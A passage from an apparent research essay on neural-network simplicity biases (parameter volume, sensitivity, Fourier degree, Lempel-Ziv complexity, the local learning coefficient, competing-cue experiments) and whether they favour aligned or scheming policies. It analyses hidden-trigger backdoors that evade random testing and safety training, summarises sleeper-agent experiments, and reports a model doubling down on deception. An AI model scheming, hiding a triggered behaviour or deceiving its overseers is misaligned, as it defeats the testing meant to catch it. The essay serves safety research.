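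The learner in the essay starts with a uniform prior over all the weight settings in some finite region. It predicts a label for each input by averaging the predictions of all these settings, then updates by Bayes' theorem when it sees the correct label. Let f* be any function the network can compute. After n predictions,

expected total error ≤ expected total error of f* + n × ε + C(f*, ε),

where errors are in bits and ε is a tolerance that one can choose freely. The last term is

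C(f*, ε) = log₂(volume of the whole region / volume of the settings that match f*).

A setting matches f* if its log-probabilities differ from those of f* by at most ε on every possible input.

The proof starts from the matching settings, which have a share 2^−C of the prior and each predict the labels nearly as well as f* does. The learner's average must therefore give the observed labels at least 2^−C times the probability that f* gives them, apart from the tolerance. Taking logarithms turns this factor into at most C extra bits of error. Singular learning theory also measures a volume of weight settings, but it requires a match only on average over the training distribution. Requiring a match on every input allows Bushnaq to drop the assumption about where inputs come from, but it usually makes the volume smaller and the limit weaker.

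Suppose f* is the direct policy and C is 40 bits. Giving the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits of error, so, ignoring the tolerance, the limit allows about four more such mistakes than f* makes. As with the limits for speed priors, all four could happen after deployment. The limit also assumes that the learner sees the correct label after every prediction and keeps updating. A deployed model usually has fixed weights and may get no correction, so it could repeat the same mistake indefinitely. Gradient descent also produces one setting of the weights, not an average over all settings.

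Bushnaq conjectures that for some architectures this kind of learning is nearly equivalent to learning with a prior over programs that have limited time and memory. If so, the arguments about short programs would apply to parameter volume with only a fixed error in the number of bits. The conjecture is probably false for networks in general, since many cannot imitate a computer, and Bushnaq has not managed to prove it even for transformers that write out their reasoning. A short program leaves many neurons unused, and it fills a large volume only if their weights can take any values. But the weights are not completely free, because they must keep the unused neurons switched off to prevent them from interfering with the program.

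## Sensitivity, frequency and rare triggers

*Sensitivity* measures how often a policy's outputs change when one bit of the input changes. Unlike program length, running time and weight norm, it depends only on the outputs, not on the machinery that produces them. Experiments have repeatedly found that transformers, the architecture behind most language models, favour functions of low sensitivity. This bias need not work against a model that behaves well until a particular trigger appears in its input, because such a model can change its behaviour on so few inputs that its average sensitivity barely rises.

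### Measuring how much an output varies

Take a function f that reads n bits and returns one bit. Its sensitivity at an input x, written s(f, x), is the number of single-bit changes to x that would change the output. Then

average sensitivity = the average of s(f, x) over all 2ⁿ inputs,

maximum sensitivity = the largest value of s(f, x) for any input.

Dividing the average by n gives the chance that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output.

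The parity of n bits has an average and a maximum sensitivity of n, because flipping any bit changes whether the number of ones is odd. A function that copies the first bit has an average and a maximum of 1. A majority vote among 20 bits, with ties counting as 0, has a maximum of 11 but an average of 3.5, because flipping one bit changes the result only when the vote is close.

*Fourier analysis* describes the same functions as sums of waves. Write each input bit as +1 or −1. The product of the bits in a set P changes sign whenever any one of them flips, so a product of many bits varies rapidly, like a high-frequency wave, and a product of few bits varies slowly. There is exactly one way to write any function as a weighted sum of such products:

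f(x) = the sum over all sets P of λ_P × (the product of the bits in P).

The number of bits in P, written |P|, is the product's *degree*, which serves as its frequency. The square of λ_P is its weight. If the outputs are also +1 or −1, the weights add up to 1 and

average sensitivity = the sum over all sets P of λ_P² × |P|.

In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) use this identity to connect the two ways of measuring variation. A function with low average sensitivity has most of its weight on products of few bits.

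### A trigger of 20 bits

Suppose a model behaves normally unless 20 particular bits of its input are all 1. Of the 2²⁰ settings of those bits, only 21 are sensitive. When all 20 are 1, flipping any of them turns the trigger off, so the sensitivity is 20. When exactly one bit is 0, flipping that bit turns the trigger on, so each of these 20 settings has a sensitivity of 1. The average is therefore

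(20 + 20 × 1) / 2²⁰ = 2 × 20 / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

The trigger is very simple by average sensitivity, but its maximum sensitivity is 20, the highest possible for 20 bits and the same as parity's. The gap between the two measures widens as the trigger gets longer. A trigger of k bits has an average sensitivity of 2k / 2ᵏ, which is 0.31 for 5 bits and 0.02 for 10, while the maximum rises with k.

Frequency also gives two answers, depending on whether the measure is normalised. If the trigger function returns 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, it equals the product of (1 + xᵢ)/2 over the 20 bits. Multiplying this out gives 2²⁰ terms, each with a coefficient of 2⁻²⁰. The total weight is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is 2²⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. This weight is centred on degree 10, because most sets of bits drawn from 20 contain around 10. A raw measure, which multiplies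 each degree by its weight and adds the results, gives the trigger almost no complexity. A normalised measure, which divides that sum by the total weight of the non-constant terms, gives it an average degree of about 10, the same as the parity of ten bits.

| The output is 1 when | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity | Average degree of the varying part |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
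| More than half of 20 bits are 1 | 3.5 | 11 | 3.6 |
| At least 18 of 20 bits are 1 | 0.0065 | 18 | 8.1 |
| All 20 bits are 1 | 0.00004 | 20 | 10 |
| An odd number of 20 bits are 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Whether a function counts as concentrated on low degrees can depend on how its outputs are labelled. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, call a function concentrated in this way if only a small fraction of its total weight is at degree k or above. With outputs of 0 and 1, about 59 per cent of the trigger's weight is at degree 10 or above. With outputs of −1 and +1, the constant part of the function has nearly all the weight, and the share at degree 10 or above falls to about two in a million.

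The trigger's description length is moderate. In a 1,000-bit input, it takes about 10 bits to give the position of 20 adjacent bits and another 20 to specify an arbitrary pattern for them, for a total of about 30 bits, the length of the trigger policy's test in the toy example. A pattern of all ones would take fewer. If the 20 bits were scattered, listing their positions alone would take about 138 bits.

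### Scores for the toy policies

To score the toy policies, suppose two bits record whether an object is gold and whether it is a coin, and 20 more bits are all 1 only in deployment. The direct policy collects gold coins, and the proxy policy collects anything gold. The trigger policy does the opposite of the direct policy when all 20 bits are 1. We can assume the scheming policy reasons its way to defecting on exactly the same inputs.

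| Policy | Average sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy | 1 | 1 |
| Direct | 1 | 2 |
| Trigger | 1.00004 | 22 |
| Scheming | 1.00004 | 22 |

Maximum sensitivity favours the proxy policy and heavily penalises the last two. Average sensitivity barely distinguishes the policies, and can even favour the intended goal over a shorter proxy. For example, if the developers wanted only unowned gold coins, the direct policy would depend on three conditions and its average sensitivity would fall to 2 × 3 / 2³ = 0.75. Each added condition makes the policy output yes on fewer inputs, so there are fewer places where its output changes.

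The trigger and scheming policies have identical scores because they give the same output for every input, so they are the same function. No measure that depends only on the function can separate them. This includes sensitivity, frequency, parameter volume and, strictly speaking, Kolmogorov complexity, since the two policies share the same shortest program. The 90 and 20 bits in the toy example are the lengths of two particular programs, which have running times of 1.01 and 4. Program length and running time can therefore separate the policies if we measure them on the program the network actually runs. The two models would behave identically until someone trained them further.

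A schemer could weigh 20 pieces of weak evidence instead of waiting for one exact sign. If it defected when more than half pointed to deployment, its decision rule would have an average sensitivity of 3.5. If it waited until at least 18 did, the average sensitivity would be 0.0065. A preference for low average sensitivity therefore works against a reckless schemer much more than a cautious one.

### The preference for low sensitivity

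*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older architecture that reads its input one item at a time. The researchers first gave networks random weights and measured the sensitivity of the functions they computed, mostly on 20-bit inputs. For comparison, a function picked at random from all possible functions would change its output on about half of all single-bit flips. With weights drawn from a wide range, the transformers were far more likely than the LSTMs to have very low sensitivity. With the starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers had somewhat less.

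They then trained transformers and LSTMs on sets of 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but among the networks that fitted the labels perfectly, transformers ended with lower sensitivity than LSTMs. When the task was the parity of 4 bits out of 40, transformers learned the rule even if 5 to 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. LSTMs fitted the training data perfectly but did little better than chance on new cases. However, LSTMs easily learned the parity of all 40 bits, which transformers struggled with. Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find consistently lower sensitivity in transformers than in LSTMs trained to judge the sentiment of real reviews.

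Hahn and Rofin explain the preference by the shape of the loss around a solution. They prove that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function of a long input, tiny random changes to its weights will change its output a great deal. For a wide transformer with outputs of −1 and +1, the result is roughly

average squared change in the output ≥ average sensitivity / n.

The right-hand side is 1 for parity and close to 0 for copying the first bit of a long input. A network that computes parity therefore occupies an isolated point in weight space, which training is unlikely to find. Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit inputs of a random function. With the transformers' predictions for the remaining inputs filled in, the resulting function was less sensitive than the original. New transformers fitted to this function were also more robust to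 changes in their weights than transformers fitted to the original.

For the 20-bit trigger, the right-hand side is about two in a million, so the theorem gives no reason to expect an isolated solution. Hahn and Rofin also prove that layer normalisation, which rescales a transformer's internal values, must strongly amplify small differences on individual inputs where the output is very sensitive. This result allows exceptions for a share H/n² of the inputs, where H is the number of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. With one head and 20 bits, about 2,600 inputs can be exceptions, far more than the trigger's 21 sensitive inputs.

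Writing out intermediate steps weakens the constraint further. To find the parity of a long string, a model can write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, so that each step depends only on the previous result and one new bit. Hahn and Rofin found that transformers trained this way tolerated weight changes well even at lengths of around 300. A schemer that wrote out its reasoning could similarly combine many pieces of evidence without any one step being very sensitive.

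Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, consider the number of inputs at each level of sensitivity, not just the average sensitivity. Their main theorem shows that, once inputs are long enough, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs where no single flip changes the output. Functions that lack such inputs have zero parameter volume in this limit. These include parity and also copying the first bit, even though its average sensitivity is only 1. Transformers do learn to copy the first bit at moderate lengths, so the limit may apply only to inputs much longer than those people use. Even if the limit did apply, the theorem would not exclude the trigger, because no single flip changes the output at 1,048,555 of the 1,048,576 settings of its bits.

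A high maximum sensitivity doesn't seem to prevent learning either. Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn the majority function, although its maximum sensitivity is more than half the length of the input. But many inputs to majority are nearly tied, so the training data contain plenty of examples of where the output should change, whereas there are almost no such examples for a rare trigger.

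### Sensitivity in image and language models

Flipping a bit has no exact equivalent for a photograph, so Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, added random noise to one patch of an image at a time and counted how often the predicted class changed. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, two transformers had sensitivities of 0.005 and 0.001 at the end of training. Two convolutional networks with similar training accuracy scored 0.08 and 0.37. On a sentence-comparison task, a transformer scored 0.002 and an LSTM 0.15.

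They also tested whether transformers just prefer to use few parts of the input. In an artificial dataset, a small set of telling words and a larger set of common words both predicted the label. A one-layer transformer relied on whichever set made its output less sensitive, even when that meant using more words. This suggests that transformers, at least very small ones, prefer low sensitivity in its own right.

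These measurements average over ordinary inputs. If no training input is within one token change of the trigger, single-token sensitivity around the training data is the same whether or not a model contains the trigger. Haris and colleagues propose a measure called *noise stability*, which applies slight noise to the whole input at once, partly because average sensitivity did not explain why only 5 to 10 of 256 tokens had a large influence on some language models. Noise stability has the same difficulty with rare behaviour. If noise flips each bit with a probability of 5 per cent, it turns off an active trigger 64 per cent of the time, but the trigger is active so rarely that this hardly affects the average.

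Random perturbations are therefore a poor way to search for triggers. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that flipping each bit with probability p changes the output with probability at most p × average sensitivity. For the trigger and 5 per cent noise, this upper bound is about two in a million. Vasudeva and colleagues prove a bound based on maximum sensitivity instead, but for the trigger it is about one half, which is too high to guarantee anything useful.

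### Low frequencies first

Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a network with six layers of 256 units to reproduce a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest. Random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high-frequency waves more than the low-frequency ones. Rahaman and colleagues concluded that the weight settings that produce high frequencies occupy a small volume of weight space.

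They found a similar order on images of handwritten digits. When they added high-frequency noise to the labels, the network matched the true labels after about 200 iterations and fitted the noise only later. It learned low-frequency noise much more readily, which harmed its performance more.

*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) treats this *spectral bias* as related to simplicity bias but distinct from it, because spectral bias concerns training dynamics. A network that learns a trigger last still ends up with it, so the order affects the final model only if training stops early or if something learned first removes the pressure to learn the rest.

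The order of learning may also reflect the data. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, raises the possibility that networks learn the most common patterns first, and that natural data happen to contain many slowly varying ones. If so, networks would learn a rare trigger late because of its rarity, whatever its degree.

Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found that changes which improved test accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to raise the frequencies of the learned function overall but lower them near the examples. They were not looking for triggers, but the result is a reason not to judge a function by its smoothness around familiar inputs.

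The trigger's high degree also depends on treating all inputs as equally likely. Suppose the trigger is on in half of the training examples and its bits are random in the rest. Checking one of the 20 bits then detects the trigger with 75 per cent accuracy. Checking whether at least 18 of them are ones raises this to 99.98 per cent or better. With such data, a network can approach the exact trigger through a series of easy approximations, each of which reduces the loss.

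### When the trigger never appears in training

A trigger's rarity among all possible inputs does not determine how often it appears in training. If training inputs were uniformly random, a million of them would contain the 20-bit trigger about once on average, with a 39 per cent chance that none did. Real inputs are far from random, so the 20 bits might encode a phrase that appears on thousands of web pages, or a date that has not yet arrived.

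If the trigger never appears during training, a policy with the triggered behaviour has the same loss on every example as a policy without it, so the data neither teach the behaviour nor remove it. Training may still affect it indirectly, because weight decay slowly shrinks any weights used only for that behaviour, and updates made for other reasons may damage them. Weights that the behaviour shares with useful parts of the network are safer, because the gradient maintains them.

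A few appearances of the sign in training can change this. Suppose the trigger policy gives the correct behaviour a probability of 1 in 1,024 whenever the sign appears. Each such example then counts 10 bits against the policy, so for an ideal Bayesian learner, six of them would outweigh a 50-bit advantage. Gradient descent may need more examples, but the loss on them would push it to change the behaviour.

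Errors in the inputs can also hide a trigger that does appear in the training data. Peters and colleagues flipped some input bits at random during training, kept the original labels, and tested the networks on clean inputs. Transformers did well on sparse parities and on majorities of an odd number of bits. They typically failed to learn random functions of a few bits, although their accuracy on the noisy data was close to the best possible. The best rule for noisy inputs tends to be less sensitive than the true one, and transformers are also biased towards less sensitive rules.

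A trigger made of one exact pattern is easy to lose in noisy data. If the trigger is a pattern of 20 ones, inputs are uniformly random, and noise flips each bit with probability p, then an observed pattern of 20 ones is genuine with probability (1 − p)²⁰. This falls below one half when p exceeds 3.4 per cent. Beyond that point, the most accurate rule for the noisy data ignores the trigger. A trigger that the input repeats in several places would be easier to learn.

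### Triggers that researchers put in

In their 2024 "sleeper agent" experiments, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave normally in most circumstances but harmfully when a particular trigger appeared, then tested whether safety training removed the harmful behaviour. According to a survey, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive standard safety methods, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, so they hid the behaviour better and appeared safe.

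The 20-bit example suggests one reason. Safety training on inputs without the trigger does not directly train what the model does when the trigger appears. Adversarial training may find inputs that nearly match the trigger, such as those with 18 or 19 of the 20 ones, and penalise bad behaviour on them. This can narrow the condition for bad behaviour from "at least 18 ones" to "all 20" without removing it. The model's average sensitivity then falls from 0.0065 to 0.00004. Removing the triggered behaviour entirely would lower it by only another 0.00004, so a preference for low average sensitivity does almost nothing to complete the removal.

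Hubinger and colleagues trained their models on examples that paired the trigger with the harmful behaviour, which rewarded a policy containing both. The behaviour's persistence therefore does not show that it would arise without such examples. In ordinary training, unless someone has tampered with the data, a network would have to acquire the condition, a second goal and the means to pursue it, even though none of these would reduce the loss. Average sensitivity penalises such a policy very little, but measures based on description length or weights may penalise it heavily. Sensitivity also does not distinguish a meaningless error from a competent attempt to disable oversight if they occur on the same inputs, although the second needs a far more complex mechanism.

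The survey also reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, found that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 sometimes "doubles down on its deception" when questioned further after scheming. This bears more directly on what ordinary development can produce than the sleeper-agent experiments do, because the model was a version of a commercial product rather than a demonstration with a planted trigger. But Apollo observed the deception persisting within a conversation, not through further training, so the finding cannot show whether safety training would have removed it. The sleeper-agent experiments used training data that required a conditional policy, so they cannot show whether a network prefers such a policy to a general one.

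## Complexity of outputs on the training data

Sensitivity compares a network's outputs on neighbouring inputs. In many experiments on simplicity bias, researchers instead list all the outputs and measure how far a compression method can shorten the list. This *output complexity* is easy to compute, but it cannot distinguish an aligned model from a schemer on the training data, because both give the same outputs there.

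### Lempel-Ziv complexity

The usual measure comes from an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads a string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as the sequence is one that has not occurred before. For example, it cuts the string 0001101001000101 into six words:

0 | 001 | 10 | 100 | 1000 | 101.

The last word is a repeat because the string ends. The alternating string 0101010101010101 has only three words, 0 | 1 | 01010101010101, because every bit after the second copies the bit two places earlier.

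Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, count the words N in both directions and use the score

K_LZ = log₂(length) × (N forwards + N backwards) / 2.

A string of only zeros or only ones scores log₂(length), which is 4 for 16 bits. At the same length, the alternating string scores 12 and the irregular string 24. The score approximates Kolmogorov complexity, sometimes poorly. For example, the digits of pi have low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print them, but they score high because Lempel-Ziv compression detects no pattern in them.

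### What the experiments found

Valle Pérez and colleagues used small networks with seven binary inputs. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so a string of 128 bits can record a network's output for every one. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and counted how often each string appeared. All the strings that appeared often had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. Results were similar when they measured complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula or by two measures related to sensitivity. When they trained the networks, those with more complex target strings generalised worse. This held even among targets with equal numbers of zeros and ones, so the effect was not due only to a bias towards strings with mostly zeros or mostly ones.

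In the 2025 version of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of 128 inputs and measured the complexity of each network's list of outputs on all 128. When the starting weights had a moderate spread, the most common list was typically simpler than the target. When the spread was very wide, the learned lists were typically more complex than the target. Even with the very wide spread, the simplest lists were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average list, but complex lists were numerous enough to outweigh this bias. With the moderate spread, the two effects almost exactly cancelled. In *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (2025), Louis adds that a bias towards simple functions helps a network generalise only if the data also come from simple functions.

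These experiments could distinguish the learned functions because they scored each one on all 128 inputs. The 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the 64 training inputs differ only on the other 64.

### Why models that fit the data tie

Let x₁ to x_m be the training inputs and y₁ to y_m the correct outputs. Suppose a complexity measure C depends on a model f only through its outputs on those inputs:

C(f) = M(f(x₁), …, f(x_m)).

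M can be Lempel-Ziv complexity, Kolmogorov complexity or any other function of the list. If f fits the data perfectly, then f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, and so

C(f) = M(y₁, …, y_m).

The right-hand side does not contain f, so every model that fits the data has the same score, including the four toy policies. A prior based on C therefore gives all of them the same weight.

Models that fit the training data imperfectly can have different complexity scores, but only because of their mistakes. Giving the position of one wrong entry in a list of a million yes-or-no answers takes about 20 bits, so one mistake changes the list's Kolmogorov complexity by at most about 20 bits, whatever the model's goal.

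The same proof applies if we add test inputs to the list. Two models that fit the training data can then differ in score only if their outputs differ on at least one test input. In the table below, an output of 1 means the policy picks up the object. The scheming policy does not pick up gold coins once a sign of deployment appears.

| Sign | Gold | Coin | Direct policy | Scheming policy | Where the input appears |
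|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Training |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Training |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Test |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Test |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Test |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Deployment only |

On the training inputs, both policies output the list 0001, which scores 5. The three test inputs extend both lists to 0001000, so the policies' scores are still equal, although every test input contains the sign. Their outputs differ only on the last row. A tester who does not know what to look for may never try such an input, especially if the sign is as rare as the 20-bit trigger.

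With the last row included, the direct policy's list, 00010001, scores 10.5, and the scheming policy's list, 00010000, scores 9, so the schemer looks simpler. If we list the same eight inputs with the sign as the last column instead of the first, the lists become 00000011 and 00000010, and the scores are reversed. Valle Pérez and colleagues say that the order of the inputs has a negligible effect as long as the order is simple. That may be true of their 128-bit strings, but when two policies differ in a single entry, the order can determine which one looks simpler.

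### A simple list from a complicated model

Suppose we have a program for a model f. A slightly longer program can run f on each training input and print the results, so

K(list | inputs) ≤ K(f) + c

for a small constant c. The complexity of the list therefore sets a lower limit on the complexity of the model. It sets no upper limit. We could give any model that fits the data a table of a million random bits, which it uses to choose its actions only after the sign appears. Its training outputs would stay the same, but K(f) would grow by about a million bits.

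More realistically, suppose a model is trained to cooperate in each of a million episodes. The list is a million ones, which a program can print using about 20 bits for the number of ones and a few more for the loop. A model that always cooperates produces this list, and so does a schemer that works out in every episode why it should cooperate.

Lempel-Ziv complexity is not a reliable lower limit on the length of the rule that produced a list of outputs, because it can be high even when the rule is short. When an experiment finds that trained networks produce simple lists, this is evidence that they behave simply on the inputs measured, but not that they have short goals or simple internal mechanisms.

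### Counting written reasoning as output

Including a model's chain of thought in the list of outputs can break the tie. If training rewards only the final answers, two models can fit the data perfectly but write different reasoning. The proof no longer applies, because the data do not determine the whole output. If training also requires the model to reproduce a particular chain of thought, the models tie again.

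This approach assumes that a schemer writes its motives down instead of reasoning about them silently. Even if it does, reading the text reveals much more than measuring its compressed length. Suppose a schemer writes the same 4,000-bit paragraph about its long-term goal in 1,000 episodes. A good compressor stores the paragraph once and then refers back to it, so the four million bits shrink to 4,000 plus 999 short references.

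### Measuring over every possible input

One can also measure the complexity of the outputs on all possible inputs, as in the experiments with seven-bit inputs. This distinguishes an aligned model from a schemer if the schemer would defect on any input. For Kolmogorov complexity, however, the full list of outputs contains the same information as the function, so K(full list) and K(f) differ by at most a constant. The measure is then description length again, and it still depends on the choice of programming language.

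The full list is also far too long for a real model, since an input of 1,000 bits has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values. For image networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a random sample of 1,000 photographs, but a sample separates the models only if it includes an input where the schemer defects. One could limit the list to inputs the model might receive, but one would have to know those inputs in advance. And if two models give the same output on every input, as the trigger and scheming policies can, they have equal complexity even on the full list.

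### Code lengths built up during training

A third approach scores the whole course of training. Before the network trains on each example, it predicts the answer, and the score increases by the number of bits needed to correct the prediction. The total is

L = the sum over t of −log₂ p(y_t | x_t, the first t − 1 examples).

Suppose there are 1,000 yes-or-no examples. A network that guesses at random on the first 100 adds 100 bits to the code length. If it then gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on each of the other 900, these add about 13 bits, for a total of about 113. This total is called a *prequential* code length, and it is low when a network learns the pattern quickly.

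For an ideal Bayesian learner, this total cannot separate the models either. Multiplying its successive predictions gives P(S), the prior probability of all the functions that fit the training set S, so L = −log₂ P(S). If the toy policies have weights of 2^−length and nothing else fits the data, then

L = −log₂(2⁻²⁰ + 2⁻²⁵ + 2⁻⁴⁰ + 2⁻⁹⁰) ≈ 19.96 bits.

This number belongs to the data and the prior, and is the same whichever policy the learner goes on to use.

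Valle Pérez and colleagues use a theorem that turns P(S) into an upper limit on the expected test error of a learner that picks among the fitting functions in proportion to their prior weights. For 1,000 training examples and 95 per cent confidence, a P(S) equivalent to 19.96 bits limits the error to about 2.4 per cent. But the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, and a schemer makes no mistakes on those. The guarantee would still hold here even though the learner would pick the scheming policy about 97 per cent of the time.

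Gradient descent is not an ideal Bayesian learner, so a run that ends in a schemer could have a different total from one that ends in an aligned model. Nearly all of the difference would arise early in training, because both models predict the training answers well once they have learned them. To treat this difference as one in the complexity of the models' goals, researchers would have to assume that the random start and the order of the examples did not cause it. They would also need to know already which run produced the schemer.

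### The local learning coefficient

A measure that reads the weights can separate models even if their outputs never differ. The *local learning coefficient*, or LLC, is the complexity measure λ from singular learning theory. Around a minimum w* of the loss, the volume V(ε) of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w* usually follows

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

as ε shrinks. (In some cases the formula has an extra logarithmic factor.) If there are two weights and the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings within ε fill a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is w₁² and the second weight has no effect, they fill a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2. Each time ε halves, it takes about λ more bits to specify the region. A lower λ means a simpler solution.

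Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate λ by moving the weights around w* with small noisy steps, using a penalty to keep them close. For n training examples,

estimated λ = (n / log n) × (average loss at the sampled settings − loss at w*).

Researchers estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) of an image network trained with various learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. Most of the runs ended with a training loss near zero, yet their LLCs differed. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum led to lower LLCs and better test accuracy. The estimates can differ between these networks because they depend on how networks with similar parameters behave on the training data, as well as on the trained network's own outputs.

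In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between a policy's expected reward and the best possible. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner and otherwise in a random place. Early in training, the mouse moved up or left at random. It later headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese. Over 25 runs, the average LLC estimates for these three stages were 28, 126 and 329. In the last stage, the estimate gradually fell in every run, although the policy hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent finding simpler ways to represent the same behaviour.

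Of the toy policies, either the schemer or the direct policy could have the lower LLC. Changing the schemer's long-term goal from paperclips to stamps would not affect its behaviour in training, so the weights that specify the goal can vary almost freely and add little to λ. The weights that carry out its extra reasoning are more constrained, because damaging them would change its behaviour. The direct policy doesn't need this reasoning, but its goal has to be right. Pope and Hubinger disagree about which of these requirements is greater, and the LLC could in principle be used to compare them.

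The trigger policy is harder to detect. If the weights for its long-term goal stay idle throughout training, changing them doesn't change the training loss, so they add nothing to λ. Only the weights that keep the trigger off during training could add to it. Goodfire's Lucius Bushnaq asks whether the same sampling method could estimate a version of λ that requires neighbouring networks to match on every input, and presumes that this version would tend to be larger. This version would include the idle weights, but the sampling would need inputs that activate them.

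Using the LLC to predict which model training produces also assumes that gradient descent behaves much like an ideal Bayesian learner. Elliott and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the two is an open problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which transformers first approached a solution that generalised, then settled on one that memorised the data and had a higher LLC. A low LLC therefore does not guarantee that training will stay at a solution.

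The estimates are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 85 in the last stage of the mouse experiment. Sampling steps that go too far make the policy no better than a generic one, while noise hides the difference in regret if the steps stay too close. With other poor settings, the sampler improves the policy it is meant to measure. Estimating λ separately for each layer might help, since Elliott and colleagues expect this to reveal internal structure that the policy alone does not show.

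Even a precise value of λ would not identify a goal. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, warns in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) that parameters in singular models have no unique role, so inspecting them cannot establish whether a model has learned what its designer intended. To use λ as a test for scheming, researchers would first have to train networks whose goals they knew, and show that λ differs more between schemers and aligned models than it varies between training runs of the same kind of model.

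## Experiments with competing cues

Researchers can find out which of two solutions a network tends to learn by training it on data that fits both. They pick two *cues*, features of the input that each indicate the right answer, and make the cues agree in every training example. Then they test the network on inputs where the cues disagree, and its answers show which cue it relies on.

Hubinger's talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* uses an experiment of this kind to introduce inductive bias. A network learns to separate blue objects of one shape from red objects of another, and is then tested on the same shapes with the colours swapped. Hubinger, who credits the example to Ajeya Cotra, says the network "always learns to generalize based on color". He proposes using the same approach to analyse whether training produces aligned or deceptive models.

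### Colour, shape and texture

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, made 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten colours with one of ten textures. In some training sets colour and shape each determined the label, and in others shape and texture did. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, and tried to recover each feature from the upper layers with a *linear decoder*, a single layer of weights applied to the network's activations. After training on colour and shape together, the decoder recovered colour almost perfectly and shape much less well. In some layers of AlexNet, shape was harder to recover than before training, although it predicted the label perfectly. After training on shape and texture together, the decoder recovered shape better than texture.

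Networks with random weights already showed the same ranking, with colour easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. How easily a cue could be decoded from an untrained network therefore predicted both results. Circuit depth would probably have predicted the second result, shape over texture, wrongly. Texture should need fewer layers than shape, because these networks combine neighbouring pixels first and each texture was recognisable within a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, while shapes occupied a square of 128 by 128.

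A decoder shows what a network represents, which may differ from what it uses. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) looked at the networks' answers instead. They used images of simple objects whose colour, scale, shape and orientation each determined which of three labels was correct. They trained a plain feedforward network, a ResNet and a vision transformer from ten random starts each. On test images where the cues disagreed, all three architectures answered mostly by colour. The ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order, and when the researchers left colour out, scale took its place.

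To estimate the complexity of each cue, Scimeca and colleagues looked for the smallest ResNet that could learn its labels with less than 1 per cent error. Colour needed 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600, shape 17,600 and orientation more than 273,000, and networks preferred the cues that needed fewer parameters. They present these figures as approximations to Kolmogorov complexity, but a parameter count within one family of networks is closer to circuit size. For example, a Python program that measures an object's orientation would almost certainly not be 200 times as long as one that reads its colour.

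They also estimated how much of weight space each cue's solutions occupy. They took a network that used a particular cue, shifted its weights by random amounts, retrained it, and measured how large the shift had to be before the network stopped returning to that cue. The required shift was largest for colour, followed by shape, scale and orientation, so this estimate put shape and scale in the wrong order. The estimate is only a loose measure of parameter volume, because it records distances from a few solutions and not the share of starting weights that lead to each cue.

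With photographs of faces, the networks relied more on ethnicity than on gender, and more on gender than on age. But such a test can only compare the cues its designers thought of. None of these three cues explained the networks' perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed, so Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

### Does colour always win?

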